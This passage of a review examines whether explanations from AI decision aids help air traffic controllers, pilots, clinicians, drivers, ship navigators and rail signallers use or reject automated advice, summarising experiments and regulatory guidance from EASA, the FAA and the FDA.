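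$$t^*=-\frac{\mathbf r\cdot\mathbf v}{|\mathbf v|^2},\qquad d=|\mathbf r+\mathbf v t^*|$$

Suppose one aircraft is flying east and another north, both at 480 knots. The first is 40 miles from the point where their paths cross and the second is 44 miles from it. They will be closest in a little over five minutes, at only 2.8 miles apart. The aid could suggest delaying the second aircraft by 25 seconds, which would increase the gap to about 5.2 miles, or it could suggest a climb, descent or turn. It then has to check that the change does not create a conflict with a third aircraft, and that the prediction allows for wind and errors in the estimated speeds.

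An air traffic conflict may have several safe solutions, so a controller who rejects a decision aid's advice isn't necessarily making a mistake. She may prefer to change altitudes because this resolves the conflict quickly, while a colleague prefers a small turn that saves fuel. Measures of appropriate reliance that count each piece of advice as right or wrong do not capture this difference.

Reliability alone may not win air traffic controllers' trust. *Heading Toward Trusted ATCO-AI Systems*, by Zhong, Goh and Woo, cites a 2005 experiment by Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman in which trust ratings for a conflict-detection aid were not high even though the aid was right every time.

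Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn studied whether air traffic controllers are more willing to accept advice that matches their own way of solving conflicts. They called this match strategic conformance. In an experiment published in 2016, 16 controllers solved simulated conflicts and later received advice they thought came from automation. Some was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different solution. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, rated them more highly and responded to them faster.

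All of the advice in the experiment came from people, but controllers believed all of it came from a machine, so the effect of its style can be separated from the effect of its source. However, whether controllers accept advice does not show whether it is safe. An aid that imitates a controller may also repeat the controller's oversights, and controllers may scrutinize advice less when it feels familiar. A sepsis alarm trained to agree with a hospital's nurses would have a similar problem.

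MAHALO, a later European research project, used machine learning to produce conflict solutions and studied both conformance and transparency in simulations with controllers. Studies need to vary the two separately because they can affect acceptance for different reasons. A controller may accept a turn without reading the display because she would have chosen it herself. If the aid recommends a climb instead, she may need the display to show that a third aircraft is in the way of the turn before she can judge the advice.

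### Explaining a runway sequence

Another European project, HAIKU, developed the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) for tower controllers at Alicante airport in Spain. ISA recommends the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one aircraft is due to take off between two landings. The second arrival then approaches faster than expected, leaving too little time for the take-off. ISA moves that arrival ahead of the departure and explains the change if the controller asks.

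ISA combines machine learning with a conventional optimisation program (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025, *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*). A learned model estimates how many seconds remain before each arriving aircraft lands. The optimiser uses these estimates, along with taxi times and rules that controllers supplied, to find the order that frees the runway soonest.

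The designers started from the controllers' tasks and decided how much a controller would have time to read at each point:

| Information | When the controller uses it | Intended reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected traffic | Before or during work | Under 5 seconds |
| New sequence and a short reason | During work | Under 10 seconds |
| Data behind the change | During work, if time allows | Under 1 minute |
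| Record of all sequence changes | After work | 1 to 5 minutes |

For the short reason, the designers chose "Expected time to use the runway", followed by the time. When the first two aircraft swap places, the message for the new leader also names the aircraft it now precedes, and the message for the other aircraft names the new leader. Hand-written rules produce these messages. The messages do not explain how the learned model estimated the landing time, and they may be wrong if the estimate is wrong. But the controller can check the expected time against the aircraft's position and speed more easily than they can check a list of SHAP values.

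An earlier review by Kirwan and colleagues found that users did not understand what some of the explanation levels were for. Some participants also missed the arrows marking a changed sequence. The reviewers considered a failed connection between ISA and the screen, which would leave the old sequence on display. They concluded that controllers must always be able to see the state of the connection, and the later design shows it. An explanation of the learned model would not have revealed that the sequence was out of date.

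These were design reviews and early sessions with simple prototypes, so they do not show whether ISA's explanations help controllers reject a bad sequence. Venditti and colleagues planned a test with a more realistic prototype for the end of 2025. The reading times they give are design targets, and a controller who takes ten seconds to read a message in a quiet demonstration might never open it in heavy traffic.

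### What pilots and designers asked for

Pilots may want explanations less often than designers expect. *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) draws on interviews with four experienced pilots, each lasting about an hour and a half. The pilots averaged 9,230 flying hours. Three were test pilots with a background in fighters, and the fourth had flown for an airline.

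Pilots wanted explanations mainly when a system's suggestion differed from what they expected, much as Tim Miller's account of surprise would predict. But they were more concerned about systems that could not cope with complicated situations. Such a system might produce unsuitable alerts that pilots have to dismiss, or need extra information from them when they are busiest. Explaining every unsuitable alert could add to their workload.

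The pilots also wanted to keep their authority over the aircraft. One recalled engineers who wanted to stop an aircraft from entering a forbidden area. He objected that the mission might be inside that area, so the system should warn the pilot but leave the decision to the pilot. Explaining the restriction would not solve this problem if the pilot could not override it.

The pilots described existing instruments that let them check a system without much interpretation. One said he did not care whether hydraulic pressure was 260 or 280 bar, as long as the gauge was in its green range. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should help pilots form expectations as well as give them feedback, and they think XAI mostly helps with feedback. The MAX pilots lacked expectations too, because nobody had told them that MCAS existed.

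Four interviews cannot show how common these views are, especially among airline pilots. The researchers were confident that a larger sample would give similar results, but they did not test this or their design guidelines. The pilots also said they had no trouble monitoring current automation, but this is weak evidence because people judge their own situation awareness poorly.

Designers raised some of the same issues in a later workshop for JARVIS, a European project developing digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) groups the concerns of 20 people involved in the project into 13 topics. Design around the user's task came up 15 times, trust 11 times and explainability 8 times. Participants asked how to present enough information without overwhelming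 operators, what should happen when the system fails, and who would then be responsible. Some asked whether operators needed an AI teammate or "just a tool".

Transparency came up only once, in a suggestion to focus on making operators trust the system instead. That approach could encourage designers to pursue higher trust ratings when operators need a way to recognise errors. The workshop lasted 25 minutes and included a competition to collect the most challenges, so the counts are a poor measure of how serious each concern was. Still, the questions show that designers wanted practical guidance on what a display should contain, and aviation regulators have begun to provide it.

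### What regulators ask of explanations

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes explanations for people who develop, certify or investigate AI systems from operational explainability, which serves pilots, controllers and other users while they work. For example, an engineer might need to know how training data affected a model's landing-time estimates, while a controller needs to know why an aircraft has moved in the runway sequence and whether to accept the change.

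In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks for operational explanations that are clear, relevant, reliable, suitably detailed and given at the right time. According to Venditti and colleagues, its guidance also highlights how long a user needs to obtain an explanation. They describe technical explainability as something to address at the start of development, and operational explainability as something to address at the end, once the system has produced its explanations. Following this order literally would repeat the practice Clancey criticised, because designers might discover too late that the available explanations do not answer the operator's question. ISA's designers avoided this problem by starting with the controllers' work.

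*A User-Centered Ontology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (Bernard, Perello-March and colleagues, 2024) offers another way to specify an explanation. Designers identify what the operator is asking about, find facts that answer the question, and state how those facts relate to it. If a controller asks why a departure has moved back, for example, the answer might connect the change to an arrival approaching faster than expected. This method would also expose the flaw in MCAS's basis for lowering the nose, since Bernard and colleagues normally require the facts to be true and the angle-of-attack reading was false. However, they count acceptance as one aim of an explanation, and a controller sometimes needs an explanation that helps her reject the advice.

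EASA also classifies AI systems by how they divide work and authority with people. The table applies EASA's six levels to a hypothetical assistant for choosing another airport when the destination closes.

| Level | Relationship with the crew | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the person's work | Highlight bad weather at nearby airports |
| 1B | Helps the person decide | Recommend an airport |
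| 2A | Cooperates on the person's goal | Prepare a route when the crew asks |
| 2B | Collaborates and can take initiative | Propose another airport and negotiate a plan |
| 3A | Acts, but people can override it | Begin the diversion unless the crew intervenes |
| 3B | Acts without the possibility of override | Divert and land after the crew loses consciousness |

The boundary between 2A and 2B matters for explanation because at 2B the system can begin to pursue a plan the crew did not request. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) treats this boundary as the point where AI may stop being "just more automation". MCAS was not AI, but it acted on its own and let pilots override it, much like a system at level 3A. It was dangerous because of how it used that authority after a sensor failed, so the classification should not replace an analysis of the task.

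The same work sets out 165 human factors requirements for teams designing aviation AI, ranging from the interface to how the organisation prepares for the system. The HAIKU researchers applied them to three prototypes. In the ISA review, questions about such requirements revealed unclear explanations and missed arrows that testing the learned model alone would not have found. However, answering yes to such questions is weaker evidence than watching operators handle a failure.

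EASA's concept papers are non-binding guidance. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed regulatory framework for AI trustworthiness in aviation and planned a second proposal to apply the framework to particular parts of the industry.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA favours introducing AI gradually and using existing aviation safety methods where possible, and it warns against describing AI as if it were a person. It also distinguishes systems whose learned behaviour stays fixed during operation from those that continue to learn. Pilots can train for a fixed system more easily because, until the next update, it will behave in flight as it did in the simulator.

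## Medicine

In experiments with clinicians, AI explanations have helped less than one might expect, especially when the AI was wrong. Clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient, should be one of the easier places to make explanations useful, because doctors often have longer to read them than pilots or air traffic controllers do. A radiologist may spend several minutes on a scan, and a team planning cancer treatment may take days.

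### How a hospital differs from a cockpit

Doctors may wait years to learn whether they were right to follow an AI system's advice, or never learn, whereas pilots usually know by the end of a flight whether they were right to follow the automation. If a radiologist agrees with an AI system that a shadow on a lung is harmless, the patient may come back with cancer two years later, possibly to a different hospital. A patient with sepsis who recovers after one dose of fluid might have recovered faster after another, but nobody can rerun the treatment to check. Clinicians therefore get little practice in recognising a system's mistakes, and researchers cannot always score its advice as right or wrong.

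Several people share a clinical decision. For example, a radiologist interprets an X-ray, an emergency physician reads the report and chooses a treatment, and a nurse gives the drug. If the AI's explanation appears only on the radiologist's screen, the other two see a conclusion without knowing that software contributed to it. Each extra person can catch an error, but may also assume that someone else has checked.

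### Marking the evidence on an X-ray

A mark on the image is one of the simplest explanations. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Some X-rays also had an annotation showing where the problem was. Annotations improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine physicians by 5.7%, bringing them level with the radiologists. The radiologists improved by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant.

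The study by Gaube and colleagues is weak evidence that non-specialists benefit more, because the two improvements are fairly close and the reported statistical model did not test whether they differed. Every suggested diagnosis was also correct, so a physician who accepted all of them without looking would have had a perfect score.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland included wrong advice in a similar experiment in 2022. Their 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system that was right about six and wrong about two. Half of the explanations were local and consisted of boxes drawn around the important regions. The rest were global in a loose sense, comparing the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

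When the AI's advice was right, physicians diagnosed correctly 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical examples. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with typical examples, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians spent about four seconds less considering advice that came with boxes and moved towards it faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers called this "reliance without verification".

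Across all cases, physicians were right about 76% of the time with boxes and 71% with typical examples. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the boxes, and might not notice how rarely physicians rejected wrong advice with either explanation. Every physician saw one explanation or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either was better than no explanation. Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples, so the explanations were probably more sensible than a program's would be.

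Two other experiments did compare the same kind of advice with and without explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy patients) was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased patients, so the improvement must have come from healthy patients, whom radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of the time with explanations and 68% without.

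*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which explanations added almost no benefit. In it, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The 0.8-point gain from the saliency map was not statistically significant.

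### A deliberately biased model

None of these experiments tested a model with a consistent bias, the kind of fault an explanation might be expected to reveal. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately built such models, including one biased towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A clinician who noticed that its heat map highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to pneumonia would have had good reason to ignore the model.

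The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

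Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps as explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and still lowered it by 9.1 points with them. The explanations may have slightly reduced the harm from the biased models, but the difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant.

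### Melanoma in dermatologists' own terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a network designed to give doctors more than a heat map by explaining its diagnoses in terms dermatologists already use. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 magnified pictures of melanomas and harmless moles with characteristics such as "grey patterns" or "white lines". The researchers trained the network to recognise these characteristics, and it diagnosed melanoma when it found at least two that indicated the disease. It then listed the characteristics in words and outlined each one on the picture.

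In the first phase of the study, clinicians diagnosed pictures without AI help, and their average balanced accuracy was 66.2%. It rose to 72.3% in the second phase, when they also saw the AI's diagnosis, and to 73.2% in the third, when they saw its explanation too. The AI's diagnosis clearly helped, but the extra 0.9 points in the third phase could have been due to chance. The AI scored 81% on its own test set, so the clinicians could probably have done better by always accepting its diagnosis.

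Explanations had a much larger effect on how the 116 clinicians felt. Their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%, compared with seeing the AI's diagnosis alone. They also agreed with wrong AI diagnoses slightly more often (67.9% versus 63.0%), though the difference was not significant. In the third phase, the program also displayed its confidence level, but clinicians trusted it just as much when that level was low.

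Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the technique used to take these pictures, tended to gain more from the explanations. Those who rarely used it did best with the diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when they saw explanations. A beginner may not be able to tell whether an outlined area contains the feature named in the explanation.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) was a follow-up with 76 dermatologists and 16 pictures. Explanations raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations, and this time the difference was statistically significant. The two studies are compatible if the true benefit is one or two points, an effect too small to detect reliably with about 100 clinicians.

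### Prescribing without a right answer

Doctors disagree about the right doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) for patients with sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured how much advice changed doctors' prescriptions, without scoring any dose as correct. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors each used a computer to prescribe for 16 patients. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by an AI system, or the AI's dose with a list of the features that had influenced it most.

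The AI's suggestion moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with prescriptions made without advice, and by 85 ml an hour when it came with the feature list. The vasopressor dose also moved by the same amount with or without the list. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice any more closely than those who didn't, so their ratings were a poor guide to how the explanations affected prescribing.

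Some doctors said the listed features made no physiological sense. The model may have learned something false, or it may have found a real pattern that doctors don't know about, and a list of features does not help a doctor decide which. Nagendran and colleagues see this as a paradox for designers, because an explanation of a new discovery may be the least convincing to an expert.

Later experiments used a simulated intensive care unit, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the bedside nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion, which was sometimes unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) reports that physicians looked longer at unsafe suggestions than at safe ones, but did not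 look longer at the explanations beside them. They noticed that something was wrong but apparently didn't expect the explanation to identify it.

### Written reasons from a language model

Written reasons might be easier for doctors to check than a list of features. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

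Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think this is because the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors.

The reported figures only partly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who read its reasoning followed it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw only a diagnosis and a short text followed it 25.0% of the time when the text was correct and 30.6% when it was not. The reasoning mostly made radiologists more willing to accept good advice, not noticeably better at rejecting bad advice. GPT-4 also gave good advice more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75% when it did not.

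The researchers tried to correct for GPT-4's varying accuracy in two ways. The step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when they adjusted for accuracy in a statistical model. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, but this also removed many of the cases where advice could make a difference.

The ranked list had the worst results when the advice was wrong. Radiologists accepted its first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. One possible reason is that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so a radiologist may stop thinking of others. Doctors are used to working through lists of possible diagnoses, but that doesn't necessarily make the format safe.

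GPT-4 was already an old model by 2026, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes on these cases. Even GPT-4, working alone, outperformed every group of radiologists in the experiment.

### Why the results differ

Explanations look most useful in studies where all the advice was correct and doctors only had to agree with it. Gaube and colleagues used only correct diagnoses, as did *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), which lists this as a limitation.

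The task also matters, because some explanations are much easier to check than others. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows the radiologist where to look. If the AI reports a lesion and she sees healthy tissue at the marked spot, she can dismiss the alarm within seconds, which may be why explanations helped radiologists clear healthy patients. A heat map can't direct her to a lesion that the AI has missed, and explanations did not help radiologists detect more disease. The intensive care doctors had no comparable way to check whether the AI had given a feature the right weight when calculating a dose.

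*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) found a similar limit in interviews with radiologists who were judging how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions and catch the AI's errors there, but did not let them check how the AI had used those lesions to assign a cancer stage.

Many of the remaining studies are too weak to settle the question. The 2026 review of medical imaging rated only eight of its 51 studies at low risk of bias, and some of those eight measured clinicians' opinions of an explanation but not their diagnoses.

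### The false-hope argument

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the best-known case against relying on explanations in medicine in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argued that current methods are unlikely to help clinicians make decisions about individual patients, and that regulators should not require them. Like Rudin, they worried that an explanation can be wrong without the user knowing.

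Even an accurate heat map leaves an "interpretability gap". Suppose a program diagnoses melanoma and highlights the lower left of the mole. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will tend to assume that the program used it, but the program may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark in the same area. Because she fills the gap with her own knowledge, the explanation seems better than it is.

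Ghassemi and her co-authors would rather see developers test the model thoroughly, first on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data and then on patients elsewhere. Such testing exposed flaws in a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. A nurse could have missed these flaws even after months of reading explanations of individual alerts. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2021. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients, and only about one in eight of those alerts was for a patient who had sepsis.

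The experiment with biased models also supports their argument. A developer who tested the pneumonia model separately on patients aged 80 or over would have found the fault quickly, whereas clinicians with heat maps mostly did not. But the developer would have to think of testing that age group, because an average over all patients could look acceptable if few were that old.

Chanda and colleagues reply that validation is important but not sufficient, because doctors need justified trust in a system before it can improve their diagnoses. They try to close the interpretability gap by naming each feature and showing where it is. This explanation is more specific than a heat map, but it is less clear whether it made doctors' trust more justified, since trust rose far more than accuracy did.

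A stronger reply concerns developers and auditors rather than the doctor at the bedside. They can use explanations to find faults across thousands of images, a use that Ghassemi and her co-authors accept. Chanda and colleagues used Grad-CAM to compare how strongly two networks responded to the mole and to the skin around it, which contains nothing useful for the diagnosis. Their own network responded 36 times as strongly to the mole as to the skin, compared with only 4 times for an ordinary network. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee used similar methods on models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and found that the models often relied on text markers and other signs of which hospital had taken the picture.

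Auditors can use explanations that are sometimes wrong, because they look for patterns over many cases and can test a suspicion by removing the text markers and running the model again. A doctor with one patient and one heat map can do neither. Leaving explanations to auditors means the doctor has no help when a well-tested model is used on an unusual patient, but the experiments so far give little reason to think that a heat map would help.

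### Alarms, roles and skills on the ward

Most of these experiments took place on a website or in a simulator, with doctors who had agreed to look at the advice. On a ward, the first obstacle is getting staff to look at it. If seven out of eight alerts are false, as at Michigan, staff may reasonably start to ignore them, and then they will not read the explanations, however good. Someone also has to be responsible for each alert, know what to do about it, and have time to do it.

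The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, uses machine learning to detect sepsis from a patient's electronic record. It was deployed in five American hospitals. When it raised an alert, a clinician could open a page in the record and confirm or dismiss it. Katharine Henry, Roy Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 that physicians or other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

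Adams and colleagues then studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had identified before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, hospital death rates were 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others. The study was not randomised, and clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients with clearer symptoms or on better-staffed wards. Suchi Saria, who led the research, has a stake in Bayesian Health, which markets the technology.

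In interviews, clinicians who used TREWS said they had come to trust the system through experience with it, endorsement by experts they respected, and evidence that it had been validated. They also valued keeping control of the decision, but did not say they needed to understand machine learning. Lee and See would class most of these reasons for trust as information about the system's performance and reputation, little of which depends on explaining a single alert.

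A successful system may still erode the skills that clinicians need when it fails, as Bainbridge warned about process plants. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

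The fall is large, but the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. If AI did cause the fall, doctors had probably grown used to the software pointing out growths and searched less carefully without it. Explaining each marked growth would not have kept them in practice at searching. A hospital could keep them in practice by scheduling some procedures without AI, although those patients would lose its help.

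### What US regulators ask of clinical software

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), depending partly on whether a doctor can check the software's recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The agency published this guidance on 6 January and replaced it with another version on 29 January.

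Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's decision without replacing her judgement. Fourth, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Under the first criterion, a program that analyzes X-rays or photographs of moles is a medical device, however well its results are explained. Explanations make a legal difference only for software that uses information already in the record, such as symptoms, test results and diagnoses. For example, a program that suggests possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and laboratory values could be exempt.

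For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the professional information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data. The FDA does not ask for SHAP values or any other particular method. Much of what it asks for is the validation evidence that Ghassemi and her co-authors wanted, though it adds that it helps to show how the software applied its logic to the patient. It also advises developers to put the most relevant information first, to avoid overloading the reader.

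Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A program that estimates someone's long-term risk of a heart attack could therefore be exempt, while one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours could not. A sepsis alarm would almost certainly count as a device. The FDA gives automation bias as a reason for this rule and says the bias increases when people have to act quickly. The National Law Review points out that the agency could treat many health care settings as time-critical, which leaves developers uncertain whether the rule applies to their software.

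The FDA assumes in its guidance that professionals with enough time and information will use their own judgement. The clinicians in the online experiments mostly worked without the pressures of a ward, and many still followed wrong advice. The fourth criterion is whether software is intended to let a doctor check its recommendation, which is easier to establish than whether doctors do check it. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to do usability testing. Including some wrong recommendations in those tests would show how often doctors catch them.

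## Vehicles, ships and control rooms

The FDA doubts that clinicians can check software when they have to act quickly. The time available varies even more among people who supervise automation in vehicles, ships and control rooms. A driver may have a second to react when her car brakes by itself. A ship's officer may have ten minutes to avoid a collision, and an electricity grid operator may be preparing for a possible fault. An explanation can do little more in one second than direct the driver's attention, but the grid operator may have time to test the system's advice before following it.

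### Drivers and messages about braking

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested what a car should tell its driver when it brakes on its own. At Stanford University, 64 students each drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. They controlled the car themselves, but it braked automatically if debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared in the road. About a second before it braked, a voice told one group what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another group why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third group both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"). A fourth group heard no message.

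Drivers who heard only what the car was doing strayed over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who also heard the reason. Drivers who heard only the reason did no better than those who heard no message. The messages made no significant difference to the five other measures of driving, which included collisions, speeding and missed stop signs.

Drivers who heard the reason rated the car higher on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability. Koo and colleagues also report that the reason alone made drivers feel best and the combined message made them feel worst, so drivers may like the safest message least. However, the averages they printed for these feelings do not match their description of the scoring, so this finding is less secure than the one about driving.

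Surprisingly, a message about braking affected steering. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they became passive about steering too. The experiment did not test this explanation.

At 150 words a minute, the seven-word combined message also takes nearly three seconds to say, so the car is already braking when the driver hears "obstacle". At 65 miles an hour, the highest speed limit on the course, a car travels about 29 metres every second. "Obstacle ahead" is shorter, and the driver can check it by looking at the road. But the car in this experiment braked for real hazards, so the results do not show whether either message would help a driver notice that her car was braking for a shadow.

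Some automation acts too fast for any message to be useful. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the American nuclear industry, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) give the example of electronic stability control, which corrects a skid without notifying the driver. They see little reason to add explanations to such a system. They point out that Boeing had also meant MCAS to work unseen. Hiding automation from operators is reasonable only if they will not have to deal with its failures.

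### Navigators supervising a ship's automation

A ship's officer has more time than a driver but has to act early. As Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) explain in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, ships respond slowly to changes in steering and speed, and when two ships meet, neither crew can be certain what the other will do. Collision rules reduce this uncertainty by requiring one of two crossing ships to manoeuvre and pass behind the other, which keeps its course and speed. The officer still has to weigh a wider safety margin against a longer detour.

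Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how he and his colleagues designed a display for supervising automatic collision avoidance. They observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information a supervisor would need, then developed the display in workshops with five navigators. The display presented the system's reasoning in layers, so the researchers could add or remove information.

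In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 navigators interpreted traffic situations at four levels of transparency. Greater transparency improved situation awareness without adding to workload, but the navigators took longer to understand a situation when the display included the system's reasoning.

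Ten more seconds of reading probably matters little on one ship. Two ships 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots have 12 minutes before they could collide, and ten seconds is less than 2% of that. But van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes plans for operators to supervise ships remotely and take over when necessary. If one person supervised six ships, she might have to read about one while another needed her attention.

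A second study of navigators had less encouraging results. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) found that extra layers of information did not improve every level of situation awareness. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. The researchers also noticed a tendency towards passive decisions, similar to what Koo and colleagues suspected in drivers. An officer who can see that the ship already has a plan may feel less need to make her own.

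Operators can receive some information about a decision aid before the voyage. In an experiment on a simplified collision avoidance task, Pharmer and colleagues told participants in advance which features of the situation an imperfect decision aid used. These participants followed the aid's advice more often and performed better. This somewhat supports Christopher Miller's view that busy operators should receive explanations during training and briefings, but it does not show that participants became better at recognising bad advice.

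### Rail signallers and automatic route setting

Railway signallers supervise automation for whole shifts and can often act before it does. On parts of the British network, a program called Automatic Route Setting (ARS) uses the timetable to set each train's route and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers can set a route before ARS does, or switch ARS off for part of the track. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience.

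Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched 21 signallers in four control centres and recorded what each was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes. On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. None left his workstation for as long as three minutes. Signallers at the same workstation behaved very differently, even with nearly identical traffic.

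The signallers then rated 19 statements about ARS. They all agreed that it performed well in normal conditions, but most thought it performed badly when trains were disrupted. They were more confident in their understanding of what it did than of why it made its decisions.

Balfe and colleagues compared the eight signallers who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least trusted ARS more, found it more predictable, and were more likely to say that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought ARS was, although laboratory studies had found that competence and reliability were the most important influences on trust.

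The design of the studies may explain this contrast. Laboratory researchers often vary the automation's reliability and measure how trust changes. The signallers all used the same mature system and had at least five years' experience of it, so there was less variation in reliability to affect their trust. Understanding could therefore account for more of the differences in trust between signallers, even if it is not more important than reliability in general.

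The study also does not show that understanding caused signallers to intervene less. Signallers who leave ARS alone may come to believe that they understand it. The groups were small, although they differed significantly on seven of the 19 statements, and only about one would be expected by chance. The researchers did not measure whether the interventions helped trains run on time, so some of the signallers who intervened most may have been correcting real mistakes.

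These signallers developed their mental models over years, without explanations from ARS. If ARS displayed the next route it was about to set, new signallers could learn faster by comparing it with their own prediction. Experienced signallers could also stop a bad decision before it affected a train. For both purposes, this preview may be more useful than an explanation of the last route ARS set.

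### Nuclear plant crews

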